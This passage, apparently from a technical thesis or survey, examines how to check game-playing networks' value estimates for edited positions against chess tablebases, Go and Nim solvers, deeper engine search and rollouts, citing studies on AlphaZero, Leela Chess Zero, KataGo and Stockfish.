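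With the queen on c8, Black can save the game by moving the rook to c4 with check. If the queen captures the rook, it attacks a2 and White's king covers b1 and b2, so Black has no legal move. Black isn't in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate. If White moves the king instead, Black takes the queen. White can do no better than a draw, and every other Black move loses, so the value is 0. With a White rook on c8 instead of the queen, the same check fails, because a rook capturing on c4 doesn't attack a2 and Black's king can move there.

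The true shift for replacing the rook with a queen is 0 − 1 = −1. A critic that relied on material would get even the sign wrong. According to Haque and colleagues' statistics, White wins 14.9% of positions with a rook on each side, loses 14.9% and draws the rest, for an average of 0. With White's queen against Black's rook, White wins 80.7% and loses 15.7%, for an average of +0.65. A critic that used only these averages would return a shift of +0.65, which is 1.65 above the true one, even though its values for the two endgames would be correct on average.

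The pair also helps test the checking procedure, since a solver can have bugs. Garrido Merchán wrote a new retrograde analysis for two chess endgames so that the reference would share no code or data with the networks under test. The paper describes comparing the number of positions with an independent public computation, and the longest distance to mate with a figure from Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis. These comparisons can expose missing positions and many faults in the backward calculation, but not an error in converting a correct result to the critic's scale. If a researcher read values for the player to move as values for White, the Saavedra pair would expose the mistake by giving +1 instead of −1.

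### Small AlphaZero networks on solved games

Studies that compare game programs with exact solutions mostly score the program's moves or its estimates of single positions, not how its estimate shifts when a position is edited. The evidence on single estimates is still relevant, because the error in a shift is the difference between the errors in the estimates for the original and edited positions.

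Grupen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained AlphaZero on ordinary tic-tac-toe, which has so few legal states that they could compare the critic's value with the true value for every one. They also played the program against a perfect opponent in 1,000 matches for each of five random seeds. The program soon learned to draw, which is the best result possible against perfect play, but its critic was badly wrong on a noticeable share of states.

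The size of the squared error shows what kind of mistake the critic made. If the truth is a draw, no estimate between −1 and 1 can have a squared error above 1. An error above 1 therefore means that the critic took a win for a loss or a loss for a win. The paper found a cluster of errors just above 1 and another above 3.5. An error of 3.5 on a won state means an estimate of about −0.87, a confident prediction of defeat. (The paper's text lists the scores 1, 0 and −1 for wins, losses and draws, but its account of the errors only makes sense with a loss at −1.)

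In some of these states, the network's move probabilities favoured the winning move while its value predicted a loss. AlphaZero's loss function trains the two outputs together but doesn't require them to agree. With search, the program can still play perfectly from the start while its critic is wrong about states that its own games rarely reach, so the disagreement doesn't show in its play. A researcher who edits a state and reads the critic directly has no search to compensate for the critic's errors.

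Grupen and colleagues couldn't check every state in 4x4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, so they had a trained program play itself 100,000 times and forced it to take the move its search gave the lowest probability. This steered the games into neglected parts of the game tree. They then collected the late-game states where the squared error exceeded 1.

| Game | High-error states found | Average squared error | After the training fixes |
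|---|---|---|---|
| 4x4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 1.29 |

The method searched for bad estimates and kept only those, so these counts aren't error rates, but they do show that such states are easy to find. In the 4x4 game, three separately trained networks misjudged the states in the collection, so comparing one network with another might not have exposed the errors. If an edit turned a correctly judged state into one of these, the value shift would be wrong by more than 1, which is half the width of the scale.

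The training fixes have two parts. First, the program sometimes chooses its training moves from the critic's estimates of the next positions instead of from its search, which pushes the critic and the move probabilities towards agreement. Second, the program generates each training state's rotations, its reflections and a version with the players' pieces swapped, and adds to the training data the one whose estimate differs most from the original's. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the combination cut the average error on states missing from training from 1.44 to 0.64. The share of all states with a squared error above 3 fell to 0.6%, about a seventh of what it had been.

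Starting training games from random legal positions worked slightly better still, though Grupen and colleagues say this doesn't scale to more complex games. This result supports the explanation that the errors came mainly from too little training on those states, since with random starts the network visited all of them many times.

The networks were small, with two residual blocks (the standard building block of AlphaZero's design) for tic-tac-toe, four for the larger games, and layers 128 units wide. The stronger Leela Chess Zero network that Haque and colleagues tested has 30 such blocks with 384 filters each, so the error rates from tic-tac-toe are weak evidence about a large chess network. Size matters less to the gap between playing well and valuing states accurately, because a larger program also trains mostly on the states its own play visits.

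Kong and colleagues found a similar contrast in the moves of AlphaZero-style programs. In Connect Four, 78.5% of the program's moves in games from the normal start were among the best according to the solver, compared with 58.9% (33 of 56) from positions that the researchers generated with random legal moves. The second sample is small, and random positions might be harder.

Their other game was Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. One version of the program had extra training on the solver's best moves. On a 10 by 11 board, it made no mistakes in 60 full games from the normal start, but it chose a best move in only 29 of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that the program is brittle in such positions because perfect play may never reach them.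 An agent could be brittle in an edited position too, even if it plays its ordinary games well.

### Chess engines against tablebases

Haque and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on three- and four-piece endgames in which the player to move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only took a longer route to the same result.

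In endings with a pawn on each side, a weak network playing without search made 474,896 mistakes in 4.7 million positions, about 10%. A strong network made 20,884, or 0.44%, and a small search with the critic at its leaves cut that to 423. The strong network's average error rate without search rose with the number of pieces, from 0.009% with three to 0.23% with four and 1.86% in a sample of one five-piece ending.

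Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by decision depth, which for a winning position is the distance to mate. The raw network made more mistakes at depths with few positions, even when the win was short. This suggests that how rare a depth is matters more than how long the win is, but they measured rarity in the tablebase and left an analysis of the training games to later work.

These figures all concern the program's choice of moves, but the case studies in the thesis also give the critic's estimates for the positions after different moves. Two of these positions form an edited pair when they differ only in where one piece stands. The table below uses the published estimates for seven positions. Each row compares one edited pair from the point of view of the side that had just moved.

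| Edit | True shift | Value shift |
|---|---|---|
| Black queen from a1 to g1 | +1 | +0.34 |
| White king from d6 to b5 | +1 | −0.01 |
| White king from c3 to d3 | +1 | −0.06 |
| White king from c3 to d5 | +1 | −0.53 |
| White king from d3 to d5 | 0 | −0.46 |

The last three rows use one ending, where White has a pawn on c7 against a rook. With the king on c3 the position is a draw, but the critic valued it at 0.91. With the king on d3 or d5 White wins, but the critic gave lower values of 0.85 and 0.39. A researcher who trusted the critic would conclude that moving the king from c3 to d5 seriously harms White, when it turns a draw into a win.

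Haque and colleagues picked these positions because the program had done something interesting there, usually a mistake, so the table can't be used to estimate how often the critic misjudges an edit. It shows that a strong network can get the sign wrong even with only four pieces on the board and an edit that moves a king one square. The positions were also legal continuations of a common starting point, so an impossible history can't explain the errors.

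Sadmine and colleagues compared the raw move choices of Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish across a wider set of endings, with a 1% sample for the five-piece ones. Stockfish chose wrongly in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela Chess Zero. They set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest available in Stockfish's settings. Stockfish lowers its strength by sometimes choosing weaker moves, so some of its errors may come from that setting rather than its network.

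Their most useful result for edited states is that Stockfish's error rate varies with whether the pawn is under attack. In won positions with a queen and rook against a single pawn, the pawn was under attack in 57.5% of the positions Stockfish played correctly and 87% of those it got wrong. From their totals, the error rate works out to about 0.39% when White attacks the pawn and 0.08% when the pawn is safe. With a lone rook against the pawn, the engine instead errs more often when the pawn is safe. An edit that moves a pawn onto an attacked square may therefore also change how reliable the engine is, making the errors on the two states less likely to cancel.

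### A Go program against an exact solver

Go has no tablebases on the scale of those for chess, but some late positions divide into separate areas with settled borders. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used a solver that works out each area on its own and combines the results to find the best moves on the whole board. The paper compared the solver with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on endgame puzzles that White wins by half a point with perfect play.

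On the 22 original puzzles, KataGo's strong network chose a winning move 58.2% of the time without search and 73.6% with a search of 100 visits. On easier positions from perfectly played continuations, the rates were 94.3% and 98.3%. More search didn't reliably help on the original puzzles, where the strong network's success rate rose and then fell as the limit increased to 102,400 visits.

In one position, only a single move won, but KataGo estimated a winning chance below 0.4 for every move it considered. In another, its estimates for the losing moves stayed high, so it couldn't separate them from the winning ones. Husna and Müller propose that later work measure such errors separately, since the estimated winning chance should approach 1 for winning moves and 0 for losing moves. Subtracting the estimate for a losing move from the estimate for a winning one would come close to a test of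 value shifts.

Close games also complicate the choice of reference. When White leads by half a point, an edit that lowers White's score by one point turns a win into a loss. The true value then shifts by −2 on the scale from −1 to 1, the largest shift possible, even though the score has hardly changed. KataGo also predicts the final score, so a researcher who wants to know how much an edited stone matters could check that prediction against the solver's exact score. The two checks measure different things, so a network might pass one and fail the other.

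### Games in which one small edit reverses the result

In chess, an extra pawn usually helps its owner. Impartial games, in which both players have the same moves available, have no similar rule of thumb. In Nim, the standard example, players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The player to move loses if the heap sizes, written in binary and added without carrying, sum to zero, and wins otherwise. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, which add up to 00, so the player to move loses. If an edit removes one counter from the heap of 3 and keeps the same player to move, the heaps become 01, 10 and 10, which add up to 01. That player now wins, so the true shift is +2. Changing any one heap in a lost position has the same effect, because it always makes the sum nonzero.

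When every heap contains a single counter, the result depends only on whether the number of heaps is odd or even, so removing a heap always reverses the winner. The true shift is +2 in half of all positions and −2 in the other half, which averages to zero. Averaging the effect of a heap over many positions would therefore suggest that heaps don't matter, even if the critic were perfect.

Odd-even rules are hard for neural networks to learn. Zhou and Riis explain that if even a small part of the position is hidden, a player can't infer anything about the winner from the rest, whereas a partly hidden chess or Go board still provides some information. Their AlphaZero-style program worked on Nim with fewer than ten heaps, but they report that its critic did no better than guessing on larger boards. A critic that has learned nothing tends to stay near the average result, so its value shift would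 be about 0 even when the true shift is +2 or −2.

Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it gets the best result from the normal start and an expert if it finds the best move in any position that can arise. In their extreme example, which starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one, a program can memorise the right first move and then choose wrong moves in the positions that follow. Strength in matches is therefore mainly evidence that a program is a champion, but evaluating edited states requires an expert.

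A one-square edit can also change who wins in Chomp. On a board with two rows, the player to move loses whenever the lower row is exactly one square shorter than the upper row, because the opponent can restore that shape after every move. Adding the missing square makes the position a win for the player to move, who can remove that square and leave the opponent in the losing position.

Some chess positions also depend on an odd-even rule, but a good critic may handle them. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that imitates a small game of Nim with pawns. Leela Chess Zero's move probabilities favoured a losing pawn move, at 50.4%, but its critic gave −0.63 after that move and +0.81 after the winning one. The failure in large games of Nim therefore doesn't show that critics fail whenever an odd-even rule matters.

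### Imperfect players and perfect answers

A critic such as AlphaZero's learns to predict games between imperfect copies of the program, so it may seem unfair to mark it against perfect play. Let V* be the game-theoretic value of a state and Vπ its policy value for the players in the training games. Then

v − V* = (v − Vπ) + (Vπ − V*)

The first bracket is the critic's error in predicting its own players, and the second is the effect of those players' mistakes. Comparing the critic with a tablebase gives only the total of the two, so the objection is correct: a disagreement with the tablebase doesn't by itself show that the critic failed at its task.

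The second bracket can be large. Kong and colleagues found that in 117 of 814 Connect Four positions (14.4%) that were lost for the player to move according to the solver, that player went on to win the self-play game. Even if the player lost all the other games, the average result was −1 + 2 × 0.144 = −0.71. A critic that predicted these games perfectly would therefore still differ from the solver's values by at least 0.29 on average.

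The objection also implies that a critic can be accurate for its own players and still be useless as a guide to Nim. In large games, if neither player can tell a won position from a lost one until the last few moves, most early positions have a policy value close to zero. A critic that returns zero for all of them predicts the results of its own games well, and its value shift of zero correctly reflects how little the edit matters to those players.

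In other cases, imperfect play can't explain the critic's prediction. If the player to move can win at once and the program's move probabilities strongly favour the winning move, the policy value is close to +1. A confident prediction of a loss is then wrong as an estimate of either the exact value or the policy value. Grupen and colleagues show a state of this kind in tic-tac-toe. Imperfect play can also be a very unlikely explanation in chess endings with very few pieces. With a search of 400 simulations, the strong network that Haque and colleagues tested made no mistakes in the roughly 54,000 three-piece positions and made mistakes in about 0.0034% of four-piece positions. At that rate, the chance of spoiling the result over 30 moves would be around one in a thousand, if the positions along the way are no harder than average.

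That estimate is optimistic. A program can preserve a win on every move but make no progress, so that the game ends in a draw under the fifty-move rule. Haque and colleagues leave measuring how often this happens to future work. Training games are also noisier than these tests, and the four-piece positions in their case studies are harder than average. The program made mistakes in several of them. Its estimate of 0.91 for the drawn position with the king on c3 might therefore be reasonable if copies of the program usually lose that position as Black. Checking this would require playing the position out many times.

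In the Saavedra pair, whether a positive shift for the queen is an error depends on whose games the critic was trained on. Beginners playing Black might well overlook the rook check on c4, and against them the queen could be the better piece, so a positive shift would be correct for a critic trained on their games. A program that searches even a few moves ahead should find the check and the stalemate that follows. If a critic trained on that program's games still valued the queen more highly, its disagreement with the tablebase would be a real error.

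## Deeper search and stronger engines as the reference

Very few of the positions researchers want to edit have exact solutions. For the rest, the usual reference is a search. A program looks ahead from the original and edited states, and the researcher subtracts one searched value from the other. This works on any legal position, but a searched value is an estimate, and it often depends on the same critic whose value shift is in doubt.

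Search helps on ordinary positions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested chess programs on 10,000 puzzles. AlphaZero solved 82.0% when it compared only its critic's values for the positions one move ahead, and 95.6% with a search of 400 simulations. Leela Chess Zero improved from 95.9% to 99.6%. Edited positions are a harder test, because the critic may misjudge the positions the search reaches as well as the one it starts from.

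### Searching both states at growing budgets

The check measures the value shift at several search budgets, counted in nodes (the positions a search examines):

1. Choose budgets that grow by a constant factor, such as 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 nodes. With one node, MCTS returns the critic's raw value.
2. Turn off any random noise in the search, and clear stored results between runs so that one search can't reuse the other's work.
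3. Search both states with the same settings at every budget, and record the values from the same player's point of view.
4. Subtract, and plot the shift against the budget together with the two values behind it.
5. Repeat a few of the searches to see how much the results vary by chance.

The table shows four invented outcomes.

| Nodes per state | Shift that holds | Shift that shrinks | Shift that reverses | Shift that appears late |
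|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | +0.40 | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| 100 | −0.62 | +0.31 | +0.12 | −0.15 |
| 10,000 | −0.64 | +0.10 | −0.35 | −0.60 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.65 | +0.02 | −0.58 | −0.80 |

A shift that disappears under deeper search was probably an error in the critic's estimate. A reversal often means that the edit allows a tactic the estimate didn't account for, and the search's best line will usually show it. A shift that appears only late in the search is easy to miss, because few researchers search a million nodes to check an edit that seems to do nothing.

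*Search-contempt* (2025), which describes a version of MCTS that searches for positions the critic evaluates wrongly, reports a chess position where the network's raw value was 0.004 but the searched value was −0.82. If an edit produced this position from one that was level by both measures, the raw shift would be about zero and the searched shift −0.82. Ordinary MCTS avoided the position in self-play, so the critic would have had little chance to learn from it.

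Equal search budgets can give unequal accuracy on the original and edited positions. Removing a queen leaves fewer legal moves, so a search with the same number of nodes looks further ahead. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran Stockfish to a fixed depth instead of a fixed time, because endgames and starting positions need different amounts of time for moves of similar quality. A researcher can run the check at equal nodes and again at equal depth, and if the shift is the same, the choice of budget doesn't matter.

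Search also changes what the value means. It scores a position as if both sides will play the best moves it has found, so a larger budget moves the score towards the game-theoretic value. In the rook-and-bishop ending, a deep enough search would shrink the shift towards zero even if the shift matched practical results. A shrinking shift is therefore evidence against the critic only if the question is about strong play.

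### Averaging and minimax

The two common kinds of search, minimax and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), combine leaf values differently. Minimax, which Stockfish uses, gives each position the value of the best move for the player to move. MCTS averages the values from all its visits.

Suppose a White move allows three replies, which the critic values for White at 0.8, 0.8 and −0.9. Minimax returns −0.9. MCTS averages over its visits, so it returns 0.23 after one visit to each reply. Once 90% of its visits go to the third reply, the average is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.73. An MCTS value can therefore keep changing long after the search has found the best reply, so if the curve is still sloping at the largest budget, the search needs more nodes.

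If the −0.9 is a mistake and the true value is also 0.8, minimax carries the whole error of −1.7 to the starting position. MCTS dilutes the error at first but then concentrates its search on that line, and recovers only if the critic's estimates further down the line are more accurate. Silver and colleagues argued for averaging because they expected a network's errors to cancel out over a large subtree, whereas alpha-beta search passes the biggest errors up to the root.

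Minimax can also create a small false shift. If 30 moves all have a true value of 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest estimate averages about +0.20, compared with +0.15 for ten moves. An edit that only cut the number of moves from 30 to 10 would therefore lower the estimated value by about 0.05 on average. The opponent's choice at the next level biases the estimate in the opposite direction, so the net effect in a real engine is harder to predict.

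Averaging reduces only errors that differ from leaf to leaf. The average of 100 independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.30 has a standard deviation of 0.03, but an error that all 100 leaves share stays the same size. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found both patterns in MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model of the game instead of its rules. In Go, averaging the value estimates over several steps of planning greatly reduced the errors. In the video game Pong, it made no significant difference because the estimates were consistently too high or too low. Some of the error came from MuZero's learned model, so the error sizes don't apply to programs that plan with the game's actual rules.

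### When the leaves share the error

Suppose an edit creates an unfamiliar feature, such as a pawn structure that no game could produce, and the critic overvalues positions that contain it. Let f be the fraction of leaf visits in which the feature is still present, and b the critic's average error on those leaves. If its errors on the other leaves average out to zero, the searched value is too high by

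f × b

With f = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the error is 0.45. The formula doesn't include the number of visits, so a million nodes leave the same error as a hundred if f doesn't change. If the original state has no such error, the searched shift is also 0.45 too high. The raw shift was 0.50 too high, so the curve is almost flat, and a researcher could easily take that as confirmation that the shift is real.

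Search reduces this error only when it reaches finished games, whose results are exact, or positions that the critic judges well. If a larger budget brings f down to 0.2, the remaining error is 0.10. Whether f falls that far depends on how long the feature lasts. Seven plies after an edit, all eight boards in AlphaZero's input date from the edit or later, and the next capture or pawn move resets a contradictory half-move clock. A fairly shallow search can therefore avoid many errors caused by an impossible history. An impossible pawn structure may last for another thirty moves, far deeper than most of the leaves.

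The players' choices within the search also affect f. If the critic overvalues a feature for White, White's moves in the search tend to preserve it and Black's tend to remove it. When White controls whether the feature stays, more search can increase f.

A program can record f by counting how many leaf visits still contain the edited feature and how many end in a finished game or a tablebase position. Few studies seem to report these counts, but they would help readers judge how much the search adds. When f is 0.9 and almost no lines reach the end of the game, the searched shift is only slightly better evidence than the raw shift.

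If the network gives the key move in the edited state a probability close to zero, a small search may never examine that move. The value also doesn't necessarily get closer to the truth at each step of the search. In some artificial chess positions named after Roger Penrose, search changed AlphaZero's value from one wrong value to another.

### Harmless stones in Go

The most direct experiment on edited states and search comes from Go. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two stones to positions from real games, choosing stones that should change neither the winner nor the best move. They tested KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, four programs built on AlphaZero's design.

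Each added stone went into territory that already belonged to one side, where an extra stone is usually a wasted turn. The edit added either one stone and a pass or one stone of each colour, so the player to move stayed the same. To confirm that a stone was harmless, Lan and colleagues used KataGo's 40-block network with a search of 800 simulations as an examiner. The examiner's winning probability for the edited position had to stay within 0.1 of its value for the original position.

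The examiner's own network might overlook the right move on the edited board, so the researchers gave it a hint. They made it search the position after a*, the best move from the original board, and used the higher of two values:

max(V(s′), 1 − V(T(s′, a*)))

V is the winning probability for the player to move, and T(s′, a*) is the position after a* is played in the edited state s′. The opponent moves next in that position, so the formula subtracts its value from 1. The same method would help in any search-budget check, as long as the researcher also provides the hint for the original state.

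A program's value counted as wrong if it was within 0.15 of the examiner's on the original board but off by at least 0.5 on the edited one. On the scale from −1 to 1, the value shift was then off by at least 0.70, when the true shift was supposed to be close to zero.

With one added stone, the KataGo network's value failed this test in 99% of the 99 games, and the rates for the other programs were 90% to 100%. A game counts as a failure if at least one of its roughly 600,000 candidate edits causes one, so these rates don't measure how likely a particular edit is to fail. With up to two added stones, the method evaluated an average of 6,152 positions before it found a failure for KataGo, 37,533 for Leela Zero and 40 for CGI. A researcher who adds one harmless stone at random would probably get a reasonable value from KataGo, but searching thousands of edits for the most striking shift is likely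 to find an error of this kind.

By those counts, playing strength is a poor guide to how well a network values edited boards. KataGo wins more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both use 800 simulations, yet failures were easier to find in its value estimates than in Leela Zero's. The networks' ranking on move choice did match their playing strength.

Lan and colleagues then repeated the test with KataGo using search, on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games. The table gives the share of games in which they found an edit that made KataGo fail. A losing move here is one that cuts the winning probability by at least 0.5.

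| Simulations | Wrong value, one stone | Wrong value, up to two stones | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

Very small searches hardly helped, and with five simulations a single stone led to a losing move in more games than with no search. At 50 simulations the failures became less common and much harder to find. The method then needed about 76,000 searches per game to find failures in the value, compared with about 1,000 evaluations for the raw network. The percentages are rough because there were only 19 games, but the drop in failures at 50 simulations is clear.

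The examiner shares its design with the programs under test, and when the target is KataGo, the examiner is KataGo with more search. If the examiner still gave the same wrong value as the target after 800 simulations, the edit didn't count as a failure, so the study can't detect errors that survive that much search. The examiner could also be wrong where the target was right, so the researchers showed 100 randomly chosen examples to three amateur players. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were harmless in 90% of the cases, and they agreed on the rest after longer discussion. They could also see that the move was a mistake in every case where the target ran without search, but in only 70% of the cases where it used search, because those errors were subtler.

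Some of the failures came from the input history rather than the stones on the board. The added stones entered the networks' input as the latest moves, which the networks relied on heavily. When Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's move probabilities over two orderings of the recent moves, the share of games with a losing move after one added stone fell from 84% to 58%, a bigger improvement than a search of 25 simulations gave.

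Fifty simulations is a small search, but some weaknesses survive larger ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo. The program won 99.9% of its games when KataGo didn't search. When KataGo searched eight positions per move, the program won 88% or 15%, depending on its own search method. Lan and colleagues object that these wins depend on a scoring rule that leaves dead stones on the board. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), similar programs won far less often as their victims searched more. But they still won 13% to 29% of their games against victims that searched 512 positions per move, without searching themselves. A search of a few hundred nodes therefore isn't a safe reference for strange Go positions.

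### Testing the engine before using it

Mészáros and colleagues used Stockfish to judge a network on unfamiliar chess boards, after first testing whether Stockfish was good enough to do so. Their network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, learned to copy Stockfish 16's choice of move from about 525 million boards. Before training, they removed 2.5 million boards on which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They therefore knew that the training data contained no such boards, whereas in most studies researchers can only guess which states are off-distribution.

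On ordinary boards the network always chose a legal move, and its move matched Stockfish's first choice 56.3% of the time. On boards with extra pieces, 97.2% of its moves were legal and 30.5% matched. With up to 15 white knights on the board, 90.2% were legal and only 2.0% matched. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because a side with three queens may have many winning moves. Puzzles avoid most of this problem, since they normally have one good move. On puzzles, the match rate fell only from 70.5% on ordinary boards to 67.7% on the excluded kinds. These results measure the moves of a network that isn't a critic, so they don't show how far off a critic's values would be.

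The test of Stockfish 17 used 1,000 puzzles of the excluded kinds and 100 ordinary boards. The middle columns below show how often Stockfish 17 found the puzzle's solution and how often it matched the move Stockfish 16 chose. The last two columns show how often the transformer matched Stockfish 17.

| Search depth | Stockfish solves the puzzle | Stockfish matches the older version | Transformer matches Stockfish, puzzles | Transformer matches Stockfish, ordinary boards |
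|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.2% | 52% | 67.9% | 42% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 62% | 67.7% | 52% |
| 20 | 99.2% | 63% | 67.7% | 57% |
| 30 | 99.4% | 64% | 67.6% | 53% |

Mészáros and colleagues chose depth 20, which did almost as well as depth 30 in much less computing time. That seems reasonable for the puzzles, where the transformer's score varies by no more than 0.3 points across depths. On ordinary boards its score varies by up to 15 points. Some of that variation is chance, since there were only 100 boards, but it also shows why a study should report its result at more than one reference depth.

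The 99% is weaker support for using Stockfish's values than it looks. The boards excluded from the transformer's training were not necessarily new to Stockfish, which was trained separately. Also, solving a puzzle requires only that the best move score highest. An engine that overrated a third queen by two pawns in every line would still choose the right move, but its value shift for adding that queen would be wrong by two pawns. Testing the values would require edited positions with known results, such as those in a tablebase.

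An engine is a valid reference only for the rules it plays by. Mészáros and colleagues tested their network on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Stockfish can't play Horde, because Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces instead of by checkmate, so they used Fairy-Stockfish, which supports variants. A researcher who removes a king from an ordinary position would likewise have to specify the rules of the resulting game.

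### Static scores, searched scores and expected results

A chess engine can report two scores for one position. The static score comes from the evaluation function alone, and the searched score comes from looking ahead and applying that function to later positions. A critic's value differs from both because it predicts the result of the game.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, show where a static score and AlphaZero's network diverge. They fitted a linear formula that predicts Stockfish 8's static score from the activity in one layer of the network. The formula accounted for more than 75% of the variance. In all 12 of the extreme errors where the predicted score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange.

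McGrath and colleagues attribute this to how the two programs search. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its static function doesn't need to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network's evaluation has to account for what comes next. They predicted the score from the network's internal activity and didn't compare it with AlphaZero's value output, but the same difference should affect value shifts.

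For example, suppose material is level and White's queen attacks Black's queen, which is defended only by a pawn. White is to move, and the edit removes that pawn. A static material count changes by one pawn, but a searched score changes by about ten, because White can now take the queen without being recaptured. If a researcher used the static count as the reference, a critic that correctly valued the position would appear to greatly overstate the pawn's effect.

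A researcher has to convert a searched score before comparing it with a critic's value. Ruoss and colleagues use the same Lichess formula as Spinnato, which gives a winning probability p, and 2p − 1 puts that probability on the critic's scale. A lead of 100 centipawns becomes 0.18 and a lead of 1,000 becomes 0.95. But on Stockfish's own scale, a player with a 100-centipawn lead wins half the games, so if nearly all the others are draws, the expected result is about 0.50. An edit that changes the score from 0 to 100 centipawns therefore gives a converted shift of 0.18 or about 0.50, depending on the formula. A critic shouldn't fail a check because of the choice of formula, so it makes sense to report the result under both.

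Forced mates need separate treatment. When Stockfish finds one, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score, and Ruoss and colleagues set the winning probability to 100% in these cases. An edit that turns a lead of 800 centipawns into a forced mate then shifts the value by about 0.10, from 0.90 to 1.00. Dropping these positions because they have no centipawn score would discard some of the most reliable reference values in the study.

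### Engines with the same blind spots

Comparing a critic with a second engine helps only if their errors differ. Suppose the errors in their value shifts are c + u₁ and c + u₂, where c is the part they share. The difference between the shifts is u₁ − u₂, which does not depend on c. With c = 0.40, u₁ = 0.02 and u₂ = −0.03, the shifts differ by only 0.05, but both are wrong by about 0.40.

Chess programs can all make the same error when judging a fortress, a position in which one side is far behind in material but the other can't break through. Guid and Bratko (2012) show a position in which White is winning and can take Black's queen with a knight. All the leading chess programs of the time took the queen, which let Black close the position with pawns and hold the draw. If a researcher had used one of these programs as the reference and the others to confirm it, all of them would have shown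 a large gain for White. Deeper search doesn't easily expose the mistake, because White can shuffle pieces for dozens of moves without changing anything.

A flat curve of score against depth can also be hard to interpret. When White is really winning, an engine's score usually rises with depth, as the search gets closer to winning more material or giving mate. A large advantage that stays exactly the same from one depth to the next may mean that White can't make progress.

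Engines can share errors for several reasons. Two networks trained by the same method may neglect the same positions, as did three networks that misjudged the same states in Grupen and colleagues' work on 4x4 tic-tac-toe. One engine may also have learned from the other. Ruoss and colleagues trained their transformers to predict Stockfish 16's scores, so comparing them with Stockfish would test how well they reproduce those scores, even where the scores are wrong.

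For a critic from Leela Chess Zero, Stockfish is a better check than another AlphaZero-style program because it uses a much smaller network, examines far more positions and scores a position by its best line instead of an average. Ruoss and colleagues say that Stockfish 16's network was trained on the estimates of an earlier version, which used human rules of thumb. But the Stockfish project also credits Leela Chess Zero with supplying training data for its networks, so the two are less independent than their designs suggest.

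Disagreement between engines of different designs is often more useful than agreement. If Leela Chess Zero gives a shift of −0.60 and Stockfish gives −0.10, the researcher can play out each engine's preferred line and have the other evaluate every position along it. Often one engine's evaluation comes close to the other's after a few moves, which identifies the move its earlier search had missed. If neither evaluation changes before the line reaches a tablebase position or the end of the game, the exact result shows which engine was wrong about that line.

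The second engine can be weaker than the one being tested. Lan and colleagues repeated their experiment in NoGo, a Go-like game in which players may not capture, and confirmed the mistakes with an older kind of MCTS that needs no trained network. The network under test had won all 1,000 of its games against this program. In half of the 20 games they examined, they still found an edit that made the network choose a losing move that the weaker program could identify as a mistake.

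## Playing the edited state out many times

A search scores a state by the best play it can find, while rollouts play the game to its end and estimate the policy value that most critics learned to predict. A researcher can estimate the value shift by running many rollouts from both the original and edited states, then subtracting one average result from the other. The critic may still help choose the moves, as it does in AlphaZero's search, but the score comes from the game's final result.

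### From a saved state to an average return

The procedure has few steps:

1. Load the original state into the simulator, including the parts the agent can't see.
2. Let the agent play on, choosing its actions the way it did during training.
3. Add up the rewards until the end of the episode, with the same discount as in the critic's training.
4. Repeat this n times with fresh random numbers and average the returns.
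5. Do the same from the edited state, and subtract the first average from the second.

If G₁ to Gₙ are the returns, the estimate for a state s is

V̂(s) = (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / n

*ProAct* (2026), which uses this average in place of a trained critic, notes that it is unbiased and that more rollouts reduce its variance. The estimate is as good on an unfamiliar state as on a familiar one because it depends only on the game's rules and the players.

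Playing out an edited state requires a simulator that can start from any state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that this is a stronger requirement than learning from ordinary play. Chess programs meet it easily, but many video games can only restart from the beginning. The simulator also needs a complete state to play from, so changing only the numbers that enter the critic isn't enough.

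Small mismatches between the rollouts and the critic's training can spoil the comparison. If the agent sampled its actions from its policy during training, rollouts that always take the most probable action measure the returns of a different policy. Discounting matters too. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps later adds only 0.37 to the return, so an accurate critic's estimates would look far too low compared with an undiscounted sum of rewards.

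Using a faster player in the rollouts also changes the value they estimate. *ProAct*'s agent is a language model, which is slow to run, so the method plays its rollouts with random actions. These rollouts estimate the state's value for a random player. In Crafter, such a player would hardly ever mine a diamond, so the rollouts would make an iron pickaxe look almost worthless.

### How many rollouts a shift needs

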